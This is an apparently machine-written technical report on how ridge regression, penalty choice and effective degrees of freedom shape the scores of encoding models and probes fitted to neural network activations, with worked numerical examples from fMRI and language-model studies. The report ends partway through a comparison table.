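# Regularised regression and the choice of penalties in encoding models built on neural network activations

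## What is an activation encoding model, and what is its score meant to show?

An activation encoding model is a regression that uses a neural network's activations to predict something measured outside the network, such as a brain response or a city's latitude. The network passes each input through layers of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation. Researchers record the activations for a set of inputs, fit the regression on some of those inputs, and score its predictions on the rest. Neuroscientists use the scores to compare artificial networks with the brain. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, use them to find out what information a network holds. In both fields, the score depends on the regression as well as the network, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

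The notation is short. With *n* examples and *d* units, the activations form a matrix $X$ with *n* rows and *d* columns. The quantity to predict, the target, is a list $y$ of *n* numbers. The regression looks for a list $w$ of *d* weights, the mapping, such that

$$y \approx Xw.$$

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations for one example, usually plus a constant.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of people reading short passages. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The larger of their two experiments has 384 sentences, in 96 passages of four, and 92,450 voxels. They fed the same sentences to GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1,600 units in each layer, and summed the activations over the words of each sentence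 to get one row of $X$. They then fitted a separate regression for each voxel, with the same $X$ and a different $y$.

The other case uses no brain data. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 language models and saved the activations on the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each name. This gave between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per place, depending on the size of the model. The targets were each place's latitude and longitude.

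### Encoders, decoders and probes

Neuroscientists name a regression by its direction relative to the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, reserve "encoding model" for a regression that predicts brain responses from a description of the stimulus, and "decoding model" for one that predicts the stimulus from brain responses. The voxel regression is an encoding model in this sense, and GPT2-XL's activations are its description of the sentence. The place regression looks more like a decoder, because the network is now the system under study and the regression predicts a fact about the world from its activity. Interpretability researchers call such a decoder a probe. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists hazards that apply to both decoders and probes, including that a decoder may succeed by using a feature that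 merely correlates with the one of interest.

The direction of prediction matters for theory, but much less for the statistics. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that an encoding model of a sensory area predicts in the direction that information flows, from stimulus to response, so it can be a candidate account of what the brain computes, while a decoder of the stimulus cannot. Both running examples use activations as predictors and have a fitted $w$, and this report calls both of them activation encoding models. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) draws a more useful distinction for this purpose, between the model of brain function (GPT2-XL), which was not trained on neural data, and the "mapping model" ($w$), whose free parameters are fitted to that data.

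### More units than examples

In the voxel case *d* is about four times *n*, and this breaks ordinary regression. Suppose the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, meaning that no sentence's activations are a weighted sum of the other sentences' activations. Then for any target at all, the weights

$$w_0 = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

reproduce the training data exactly: multiply by $X$ and the result is $y$. Nor is $w_0$ alone. Add to it any vector $v$ for which $Xv = 0$ and every training prediction stays where it was. Such vectors fill a space of $d - n$ dimensions, which for 1,600 units and 384 sentences is 1,216.

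For instance, two training examples might have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) across three units, and targets 3 and −1. The weights $(3-t,\ -1-t,\ t)$ fit both examples perfectly for every value of *t*. The prediction for a new example with activations (0, 0, 1) is *t*, which can be any number, so the training data do not constrain it at all.

The argument doesn't depend on where $y$ came from, so the fit would be just as perfect if we replaced the voxel's responses with coin flips. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about decoders, where overfitting can produce high accuracy on the training set even when the responses contain no information about the stimulus.

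Recent work on language models can have even more predictors relative to observations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers added activation patterns for 500 concepts, one at a time, to the hidden state of the language model Gemma3-27B and recorded how often the model reported an injected thought. They then predicted that rate from the pattern, which has 5,376 dimensions. An unpenalised regression could match all 500 rates exactly, even if the rates were randomly shuffled among the concepts. The informative score is therefore the $R^2$ of 0.444 (a measure defined below) on concepts left out of the fit. Like the other two groups, they used ridge regression, the usual remedy, which penalises large weights and so selects one solution among the infinitely many.

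The place case has more examples than units, so ordinary least squares can no longer fit an arbitrary target exactly. But even if the target is pure noise, it still achieves an average training $R^2$ of $d/(n-1)$, where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ the number of training examples. With 8,192 units and 30,000 training places, for example, that is about 0.27. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe with thousands of weights could memorise a good deal.

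### Held-out data

Researchers score the regression on examples that were not used to fit it, commonly by dividing their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training data, choose settings such as the strength of the penalty on the validation data, and use the test data only to measure accuracy.

With only 384 sentences, a large test set leaves much less data for fitting the regression. Cross-validation avoids this by using every example for both fitting and testing, in different rounds. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into *k* equal parts, or folds, fits the regression on all but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each fold. With 500 concepts and five folds, each regression trains on 400 concepts and predicts the remaining 100, so every concept gets one prediction from a regression that wasn't trained on it. Setting *k* equal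 to *n*, the number of examples, gives leave-one-out cross-validation. Gurnee and Tegmark kept a separate test set and used leave-one-out inside the training set to pick the penalty. Feghhi and colleagues, with far fewer examples, used nested cross-validation, with an inner round of folds for the penalty and an outer round for the score.

### Two scores that can disagree

The commonest scores are the out-of-sample $R^2$ and the Pearson correlation. The former compares the regression with a rival that ignores the activations and always predicts the mean of the training targets:

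$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{training mean}}}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error on held-out examples. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the regression predicted only as well as the training mean. The in-sample $R^2$ of a least-squares fit stays between 0 and 1, but the out-of-sample version has no lower limit, as Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) stress in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*. A regression that has fitted noise can easily do worse than the mean and score below 0.

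Hawinkel and colleagues also note that this quantity depends on the size of the training set. It is a fact about a fitted procedure, and the strength of the relation between activations and target is only one ingredient. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, works out how much the other ingredients matter. For ordinary least squares under leave-one-out cross-validation, if the units explain a share $\rho^2$ of the target's variance in the population, the expected score is close to

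$$\rho^2 - (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d+1}{n-d-1},$$

and that is the favourable case, in which no few examples have outsized influence on the fit. Put in $\rho^2 = 0.5$, 1,000 examples and 200 units, and the expected score is about 0.37. Add 400 units that carry nothing about the target, so that $\rho^2$ is still 0.5, and it falls to about −0.25. The information is all still there. The regression just can't recover it from 1,000 examples without a penalty.

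Tipton's example is an earlier personality study in which researchers predicted traits of 624 people from 1,821 measures of their smartphone use and reported held-out correlations between 0.20 and 0.40. They judged those values against benchmarks for how strongly psychological variables relate to each other. Tipton objects that such benchmarks can't be used to distinguish a weak relation from a strong one that the design was too small to recover. The same objection applies to a low score for a layer of a language model.

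Pearson's correlation measures how closely predictions and targets rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of the predictions' scale or offset. Suppose three held-out cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the training mean is 30. Predictions of 20, 30 and 40 are too close to the mean, but their correlation with the true latitudes is 1, and their $R^2$ is 0.75. Adding 20 degrees to each prediction gives 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is still 1, but $R^2$ drops to −0.75, which is worse than predicting 30 every time. In an ordinary least-squares fit with a constant, the squared correlation on the training data equals $R^2$, but Tipton shows that this equality does not hold out of sample.

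The best score depends on the question. Feghhi and colleagues chose $R^2$ because they wanted to measure how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL is also explained by a simpler set of features, and fractions of variance suit that comparison. Someone who cares only whether a layer orders cities from south to north may reasonably prefer a correlation. But a correlation of 0.2 and an $R^2$ of 0.2 represent very different levels of performance, so anyone comparing papers first has to check which score each paper reports.

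Feghhi and colleagues set negative voxel scores to zero before averaging, so that badly predicted, noisy voxels would not dominate the average. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that voxels with no signal can only raise the average.

### The noise ceiling

On this measure, GPT2-XL's average score across participants was 0.032 in one of the two experiments and 0.037 in the other. Whether those scores are poor depends on how much of the signal any model could predict. *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework*, a guide by the neuroscience group Gallant Lab to fitting such models voxel by voxel, describes the usual way to estimate this, which is to show participants the same stimulus several times. An encoding model makes the same prediction on every repetition, so it can explain only the part of the response that repeats. The share of variance that repeats is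 called the explainable variance, and it sets the noise ceiling, the best score that the measurement noise allows.

If the repeatable part of a voxel's response has variance 1 and the noise has variance 9, the ceiling for a single recording is an $R^2$ of 1/10. Averaging three repetitions cuts the noise variance to 3 and raises the ceiling to 1/4. An $R^2$ of 0.03 is therefore 30 per cent of the ceiling for a single recording, but 12 per cent of the ceiling for the average. Researchers often divide by the ceiling to make scores comparable across voxels, though the results then depend on how well the ceiling was estimated. Scores for predicting a city's latitude don't need this correction because latitude doesn't change between readings.

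A ceiling only limits how well a model can predict a voxel's response. If the voxel responds more strongly to the opening sentence of every passage on every repetition, that response counts as explainable, along with any response to meaning.

### From a score to a claim

People use these scores to draw conclusions about the network. Gallant Lab reasons that if a set of features predicts a voxel significantly, the voxel represents some of the information in those features, and that the best-predicting set is the best hypothesis about what it represents. A 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which scored 43 models on three brain datasets, drew a stronger conclusion. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT2-XL scored highest, with 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset, and that models that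 were better at predicting the next word had higher scores. Schrimpf's group took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the human brain understands language.

An inference of this kind has three steps:

1. The score estimates accuracy on new items.
2. The accuracy comes from what the activations carry about the matter in question, such as meaning or geography.
3. A higher score means a network closer to the target system.

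Each can fail while the others hold.

A score on held-out items doesn't show that a model generalises to new items if the test items are not really new. Hadidi and colleagues found that the 2021 study had let sentences from one passage fall on both sides of the split. With such splits, a baseline that contained no language, only a record of which items were close together in time, did as well as GPT2-XL or better. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline dropped to zero and GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above it. So the original score was inflated, but the activations did predict something. They add that many studies in the field avoid this mistake. Test items can also be new to different degrees, and a score supports only claims about the kind of novelty tested. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that separates one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. It should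 work on fresh recordings of the same two photographs even if the recordings come from the retina, so its success would not be evidence that the recorded activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general.

Even on properly new items, a model can predict accurately for reasons other than the one being tested. Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length, its position in the passage and context-free word vectors together predicted the voxels nearly as well as GPT2-XL in one experiment and better in the other. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that context-free word vectors also predict the coordinates of places, though less accurately than Llama-2 does. The mapping can also supply information that the network lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a network that holds only a separate marker for each country. A probe could give each marker a weight equal to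 that country's latitude, and would then place every city at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned the geography from its training targets and stored it in $w$.

Even when the activations carry the relevant information, a higher score may not mean that the network is closer to the brain. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a flexible enough mapping can turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one, erasing the difference the comparison was meant to measure. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that many different sets of features can yield identical predictions, so success does not single out the features used in the model. They call the contrary assumption the "feature fallacy". Similarly, a probe can show that a network holds information without showing that the network uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark state that a high held-out score for latitude does not imply that the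 language model uses latitude when it produces text.

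## What does ridge regression do when there are more activations than examples?

Ridge regression adds one term to the quantity that least squares minimises. It finds the weights that make

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $\|\cdot\|^2$ stands for a sum of squares. The first term is the error on the training data and the second grows with the size of the weights. The penalty λ sets how much training error the researcher will accept in exchange for smaller weights. For any λ above zero, exactly one set of weights minimises the sum, however many units the network has:

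$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I_d)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $I_d$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hoerl first suggested the method in 1962, and Hoerl and Kennard developed it in *Ridge Regression* (1970) for data with more examples than predictors. Their predictors were so strongly correlated that least squares often gave weights too large to make physical sense. The problem is more severe when *d* exceeds *n*, because $X^\top X$ then has no inverse. Adding λ to its diagonal gives it one.

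For GPT2-XL's 1,600 units, the formula requires the inverse of a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix. A line of algebra gives the same weights in another form:

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I_n)^{-1} y.$$

The matrix to invert now has one row per example, so 384 sentences need only a 384 × 384 matrix. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so this step takes about 70 times less computation. With 5,376 activations and 400 training concepts, it takes about 2,400 times less. The entries of $XX^\top$ are dot products between pairs of examples, so extra activations add to the work of computing those entries but don't enlarge the matrix.

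In the earlier case of two training examples and three units, any prediction for (0, 0, 1) was consistent with the data. With λ = 1, ridge regression gives the weights (1.25, −0.75, 0.5) and predicts 0.5. It does not fit the training data exactly, predicting 1.75 and −0.25 instead of 3 and −1.

### One shrinkage factor per direction

The singular value decomposition shows where the penalty acts. It writes the activations as a sum of simple patterns,

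$$X = \sum_j s_j\, u_j v_j^\top.$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction in activation space, a weighted combination of units. The singular value $s_j$ measures how much the training examples vary along that direction, and $u_j$ lists where each example falls on it. If every unit has mean zero, the $v_j$ are the principal directions and $s_j^2/n$ is the variance along each. At most *n* singular values can be above zero.

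The directions are at right angles to one another, so the ridge problem splits into a separate small problem for each. Write $c_j = u_j^\top y$ for the part of the target that follows direction *j*, and $a_j$ for the weight on that direction. The task is to minimise

$$(c_j - s_j a_j)^2 + \lambda a_j^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $a_j = s_j c_j/(s_j^2+\lambda)$. The direction therefore contributes

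$$s_j a_j = \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}\; c_j$$

to the predictions. Least squares would contribute $c_j$ in full. The fraction in front is the shrinkage factor.

Suppose that there are three directions with singular values 10, 3 and 1, that λ is 9, and that $c_j$ is 6 for each direction:

| Singular value | Shrinkage factor | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
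| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |

In this example, least squares puts its largest weight on the direction in which the examples differ least. Ridge regression removes nine tenths of that weight but barely changes the weight on the direction in which they differ most. It multiplies each weight by $s_j^2/(s_j^2 + \lambda)$, so a direction with $s_j^2 = \lambda$ always loses half its weight. The sum of these factors, about 1.52 here, is the effective degrees of freedom of the fit.

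Least squares does not determine the weights along directions in which the training examples do not vary. Ridge regression sets these weights to zero, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

A value of λ is hard to interpret without the singular values. Papers also scale λ differently. In *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*, Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) write $n\lambda$ where the formulas above have λ. They trained each regression on 83 sounds, so λ = 0.1 in their notation is λ = 8.3 here.

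### Bias and variance

Shrinking the weights biases them, but it can still improve the predictions because it makes the weights less sensitive to noise. Suppose that the target is a weighted sum of the activations plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The least-squares weight along direction $j$ then has standard deviation $\sigma/s_j$, which is ten times as large for the third direction in the table as for the first. Hoerl and Kennard started from the expected squared distance between the least-squares weights and the true ones. This is the sum of the squared standard deviations, $\sigma^2\sum_j 1/s_j^2$, so one tiny singular value is enough to make it very large.

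Let $h_j$ be the shrinkage factor and $\theta_j$ the true weight along direction *j*. The expected squared error in that direction's contribution is

$$(1-h_j)^2 s_j^2\theta_j^2 \;+\; h_j^2\sigma^2.$$

The first part is the squared bias, which rises as λ grows, and the second is the variance, which falls. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) derive both in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* for the case where the activations are fixed and only the noise in the target changes.

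If the true weight in each of the three directions is 1 and the noise variance is 9, least squares has no bias and a variance of 9 per direction, for a total error of 27. With λ = 9, the squared bias is 3.7 and the variance is 9.9, so the total error falls by about half, to 13.7. Increasing λ to 100 cuts the variance to 2.3 but raises the squared bias to 33.6, for a total of 35.9, which is worse than using no penalty.

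Hoerl and Kennard proved that there is always some positive λ for which the estimated weights are closer to the true ones, on average, than those from least squares. As λ rises from zero, the variance falls at once, while the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ² at first, so a small enough λ reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. But the proof requires $X^\top X$ to have an inverse, so it doesn't cover layers with more units than training examples. The range of λ that guarantees an improvement also depends on the noise variance and the true weights, which are both unknown, so researchers usually choose λ by its accuracy on data left out of the fit.

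### A prior on the weights

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian reading, which Hoerl and Kennard already noted. Suppose that, before seeing any data, a researcher believes that each weight comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If the noise is Gaussian too, the most probable weights given the data are the ridge weights with

$$\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2.$$

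In the example, a noise variance of 9 and weights of typical size 1 give λ = 9, the penalty that minimises the total error. *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors* (2019) calls this belief a spherical prior because it gives every weight the same variance and no correlation with the others.

When every weight has the same prior, a unit whose activation varies more has a larger expected contribution, because a unit's contribution is its weight times its activation. Rescaling the units therefore changes the assumption about how much each one contributes. Suppose there are 100 examples and two uncorrelated units with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If the researcher only subtracts each unit's mean, the singular values are 10 and 1, and λ = 9 keeps 92 per cent of the first unit's contribution and 10 per cent of the second's. Z-scoring also divides each unit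 by its standard deviation, which makes both singular values 10, so the same λ keeps 92 per cent of each unit's contribution.

Al-Tahan and colleagues made this choice deliberately when they predicted fMRI responses to natural sounds from the activations of auditory networks. They centred each unit without normalising it, so that units with greater variance could contribute more. They computed the means on the training sounds alone and applied them to the test sounds. Many other researchers have made such a choice without stating it. The 2019 paper shows that several earlier fMRI studies had in effect used unequal priors by transforming their features before running ordinary ridge regression.

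There are reasons both to standardise activations and to only centre them. Hoerl and Kennard standardised their predictors, which makes sense for industrial measurements such as temperature and pressure, whose relative scale is arbitrary. The units of one layer already share a scale, and z-scoring inflates a nearly constant unit until it counts as much as any other. But if a few units have huge variance for reasons unrelated to the target, centring alone leaves them almost unpenalised while the rest shrink.

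Z-scoring also makes ridge predictions depend on which units serve as the axes of activation space. In the $n \times n$ form, the predictions depend on the activations only through dot products between examples, and rotating the axes before fitting leaves these unchanged unless the activations are then z-scored. Two studies of the same layer with the same λ can therefore fit different models if only one z-scores the units, and a comparison between networks should at least treat the units of both in the same way.

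### As the penalty approaches zero

When there are more units than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. As λ approaches zero, the ridge weights approach the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, $w_0 = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$. In the two-example case, this fit has weights (7/3, −5/3, 2/3). Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, point out that statistical software often returns this minimum-norm fit by default.

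Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent also converges to the minimum-norm fit if it starts from zero weights and takes small enough steps. Stopping early has an effect close to that of a ridge penalty, so a researcher who trains a linear probe this way and stops before convergence has penalised it without setting a λ.

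Hastie and colleagues also worked out how well the unpenalised fit predicts new examples. In their simplest case the units are independent with variance 1, the true weights have squared length $r^2$, and both *n* and *d* are large with ratio $\gamma = d/n$. The expected squared error, over and above the noise in the new targets, is

$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for } \gamma<1, \qquad r^2\left(1-\frac1\gamma\right)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for } \gamma>1.$$

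Both expressions go to infinity as *d* approaches *n*. With $r^2 = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,000 training examples, the error is 1 for a layer of 500 units, 19 for 950 units and about 4.1 for 4,000 units. Predicting zero every time would give an error of 5. All three layers determine the target equally well apart from the noise, but in a comparison without a penalty, the 950-unit layer would rank far behind the other two.

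The peak occurs because some singular values are almost zero when *d* is close to *n*, and dividing by them magnifies the noise. With many more units than examples, an exact fit can use smaller weights spread over more columns, so the variance falls again. The relevant *n* is the number of examples in each training fold, so changing the number of folds can move a layer closer to the peak or further from it.

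A well-chosen penalty removes the peak. The best λ in this setting is $d\sigma^2/r^2$, or 190 for the layer of 950 units. This is the Bayesian formula with $r^2/d$ as the average squared weight. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove under much weaker assumptions that the error at the best penalty changes steadily with *d/n*, without a peak.

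### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Even with far more predictors than examples, a regression may not need a penalty. Kobak and colleagues found this in real data when they predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation selected a clearly positive λ. With all 3,116, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ on the grid, and for four of the others the error with λ near zero was almost as low as the minimum.

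They then simulated 64 examples of weakly correlated predictors that all had the same effect on the target. Beyond about 600 predictors, the best λ was below zero, and with 1,000 it was −150.

A negative penalty rewards large weights, which can make sense because the data already contain a penalty. Kobak and colleagues proved that if one adds a very large number of random, low-variance columns to $X$ and takes the minimum-norm fit, the predictions converge to those of ridge regression on the original columns. This happens because many small, independent columns add roughly the same amount to every diagonal entry of $XX^\top$ and almost nothing elsewhere, as adding $\lambda I_n$ does. In the simulation, the independent variation of 1,000 predictors adds about 1,000 to each diagonal entry. If that is more shrinkage than the problem needs, a λ of −150 removes some of it.

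This over-shrinkage affects only new examples. On the training data, the low-variance directions help to reproduce the targets exactly. For a new example, their values are unrelated to those in training and their contributions mostly cancel, so the prediction comes mainly from the high-variance directions and is shrunken. Timmermans and Alvarez's formulas keep the activations fixed, so they do not include this effect and always give a positive best penalty when there is noise.

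On new data from the same source, the best λ can be zero or negative only if *d* is well above *n*, the target depends mainly on high-variance directions, and the noise is not too strong. Patil and colleagues compile and extend the known results. The best λ is positive when there are fewer units than examples. It is also positive for any *d* if the units are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the true weights point in a random direction. These guarantees weaken when the test data differ from the training data. For instance, if the relation between activations and target changes, a negative λ can be best even with more examples than units.

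In the case closest to a neural network, Kobak and colleagues used 2,000 random nonlinear features of handwritten digit images, with 64 training images, and found that the best λ was about −80. They calculated this from the 80 of their 100 training sets whose smallest squared singular value was above 100. In the other 20, the error became very large when λ was close to the negative of the smallest squared singular value, because the formula then divides by almost zero. This is a good reason to keep λ at zero or above in practice, but the grid should still include very small values. Al-Tahan and colleagues' grid of 100 penalties starts at $10^{-50}$, which is effectively zero. If cross-validation selects a value near the bottom of the grid, the low-variance directions may still strongly regularise the mapping.

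### Alternatives to ridge

Principal-component regression keeps the directions with the largest variance and discards the rest. In the example, keeping two of the three directions gives factors of 1, 1 and 0, compared with 0.917, 0.5 and 0.1 for ridge. The method works well when the target depends on high-variance directions, but it can't capture any part of the target that depends on a discarded direction.

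Some researchers use principal components and ridge regression together. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) predicted brain responses to 906 photographs from language models' activations for the photographs' captions. They kept enough principal components to cover 99 per cent of the activations' variance and ran ridge regression on those. In the three-direction example, this rule would drop the third direction, even if it were the only one related to the target, because the first two hold 109/110 of the variance.

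Partial least squares uses the target to choose its directions. It adds them one at a time, each with the greatest remaining covariance with the target, so a direction of modest variance can enter early if it predicts well. With few examples, a direction can also enter early because of a chance correlation. Both methods replace λ with a number of directions, which the researcher still has to choose.

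The lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Kobak and colleagues describe such sparse methods as the standard approach when predictors far outnumber examples. The lasso suits a target that depends on a few units. If many correlated units share the information, it tends to keep a few of them more or less arbitrarily. Its solution also depends on the axes of activation space, even without z-scoring. Unlike ridge, it has no closed formula, which makes it slower to fit when there are thousands of targets.

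### One decomposition for many regressions

A brain-encoding study may fit a regression for each of several hundred thousand voxels and try a dozen penalties for each. Ridge regression makes this affordable. If $Y$ has one column per target, all the weights together are

$$\hat W = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2+\lambda}\right)U^\top Y,$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the $u_j$ and $v_j$. The expensive step is the decomposition, and it involves only $X$. A new λ changes only the numbers on the diagonal, and a new voxel only adds a column to $Y$.

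Ahmadi, Bellec and Glatard (2024), in *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding*, measured the savings on recordings of six people watching the television series *Friends*. The full data have 69,202 time points per person, 16,384 activations from an image-recognition network at each time point, and up to 281,532 voxels. They estimate that fitting $t$ targets with one penalty takes on the order of $d^3t + d^2nt$ multiplications if each target is computed separately, and $d^3 + d^2n + dnt$ if all targets share the part that depends only on $X$. For the participant with 264,805 voxels, sharing reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of nearly 19,000.

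One option in the widely used scikit-learn library fits each target separately, so it repeats the decomposition of $X$ every time and loses the savings from sharing it. On a cut-down dataset of 1,000 time points and 2,000 voxels, with 11 penalties, this took about 1,000 seconds on eight machines, while the shared computation took about one second on a single machine. Ahmadi and colleagues solved this by giving each machine a large batch of voxels and decomposing $X$ once per batch. With 10,000 time points and all the voxels, eight machines with 32 threads each ran 30 to 33 times as fast as a single thread on one machine. The study used one λ for all voxels, but the same decomposition can also serve a separate λ for each voxel with little extra computation.

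## How flexible is the fitted mapping?

The number of weights is a poor guide to how closely a ridge regression can follow its training targets. A better guide comes from writing out its predictions for the training examples:

$$\hat y = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X+\lambda I_d)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the amount by which the prediction for example *i* rises when that example's own target rises by 1 and the other targets stay the same. If it is close to 1, the mapping will reproduce almost any target for that example, noise included. The effective degrees of freedom, or df, is the sum of these entries, which is the trace of $H$:

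$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}.$$

The last form is the sum of the shrinkage factors, which are the eigenvalues of $H$. According to *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013), Wahba introduced this use of the trace in 1983, under the name "equivalent degrees of freedom".

With no penalty, every direction in which the training examples vary counts as 1, so df equals the rank of $X$, which is at most the smaller of *n* and *d*. As λ grows, every factor shrinks and df falls steadily towards 0. (A constant term without a penalty adds 1 throughout.)

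Suppose a layer has 5,000 units, there are 400 training examples, and the squared singular values fall off as $10{,}000/j^2$, so the first is 10,000 and the twentieth is 25. With λ = 25, df is 29.9. The mapping has 5,000 weights, but it is about as flexible in fitting the training targets as least squares with 30 predictors. It still uses far more than 30 directions, since the first 20 contribute about 15.5 to df and the other 380 contribute about 14.4, or 0.04 each on average.

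### The gap between training error and fresh error

Suppose that participants read the training sentences a second time. The activations are the same, but the brain responses contain new noise. If the noise is independent across examples with variance $\sigma^2$, and the researcher fixed λ before seeing the targets, the training error will be lower than the error on these fresh responses by

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}}{n}$$

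on average. The covariance appears because each prediction has absorbed some of the noise in its own training target. For ridge regression, the share absorbed is $H_{ii}$, so the covariance is $\sigma^2H_{ii}$. The fresh noise has no such relation to the predictions. When one expands the two squared errors and subtracts, only this term remains.

With 400 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a df of 30, the gap between training error and error on fresh responses is 0.15. A mapping that fits the training data exactly has a df of 400 and a gap of 2. Its training error is zero and its error on fresh responses is 2, half from the noise in those responses and half from the training noise it has fitted.

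The covariance also defines df for procedures that have no matrix $H$. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) gives the definition for any fitting method as the summed covariance divided by $\sigma^2$. For least squares with *d* linearly independent predictors, this equals *d*, which is where the name comes from.

A researcher could estimate the error on fresh responses by adding $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}/n$ to the training error, but this requires the noise variance, which is rarely known. It also requires independent noise, and brain recordings made close together in time usually share some noise. A prediction can then pick up the noise in its own target through the targets of neighbouring examples, and the trace does not include this effect.

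### Why the formula does not cover new inputs

Held-out sentences differ from the training sentences, so their activations may vary along directions in which the training data hardly varied. The weights there are poorly determined. For least squares with normally distributed activations and a target that depends on them linearly, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the average gap between training error and error on new inputs as

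$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right).$$

With 400 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the two gaps are:

| Units (= df) | Fresh targets, same inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 380 | 1.9 | 21 |

The simpler formula is a good approximation when df is a small fraction of *n* and a very bad one when it is not.

The df is even less informative about error on new inputs when there are more units than examples, because every exact fit has a df of *n*. For example, with 1,000 training examples and independent units of equal variance, the minimum-norm fits for 1,100 units and for 4,000 units both have a df of 1,000. But fitting the noise in the training data adds 10 times $\sigma^2$ to the error on new inputs with 1,100 units, and only a third of $\sigma^2$ with 4,000.

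Patil and colleagues propose a second measure that distinguishes such fits. They train the procedure on pure noise, measure the gap between its training error and its error on new inputs, and ask how many predictors ordinary least squares would need to produce the same gap. By this measure, the layer of 1,100 units has about 910 degrees of freedom and the layer of 4,000 units has about 465. The measure takes more work to compute than the trace because it requires estimating the error on new inputs.

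A strong penalty can make the error on new inputs smaller than the error on fresh targets for the training inputs, reversing the usual order. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, simulated this with 300 training examples, 100 units and a target of pure noise. Once λ passed about 250, ridge predictions varied less at new inputs than at the training inputs. As λ grew further, the ratio of the new-input variance to the training-input variance approached 0.75. This happens because the prediction for a training example depends partly on that example's own noisy target, whereas the prediction for a new example does not. Under a heavy penalty, that contribution is a sizeable part of what remains of the training prediction.

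The ratio df/*n* does carry some information about new inputs. With many units and examples, Patil and colleagues show, a penalty of λ on the training data corresponds to a penalty of about

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mathrm{df}/n}$$

in the population from which the examples come. For a df of 30 and 400 examples, this is only 8 per cent more than λ. For a df of 300 it is four times λ. This is the hidden shrinkage that can make a zero or negative penalty the best choice.

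### The same penalty on two networks

Since df depends on the singular values, one λ can allow very different flexibility in two networks. Suppose that four directions in network A have squared singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and that network B has the same total variance spread evenly, at 27.775 for each direction. The shrinkage factors are:

| Network and penalty | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | df |
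|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, λ = 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 1.51 |
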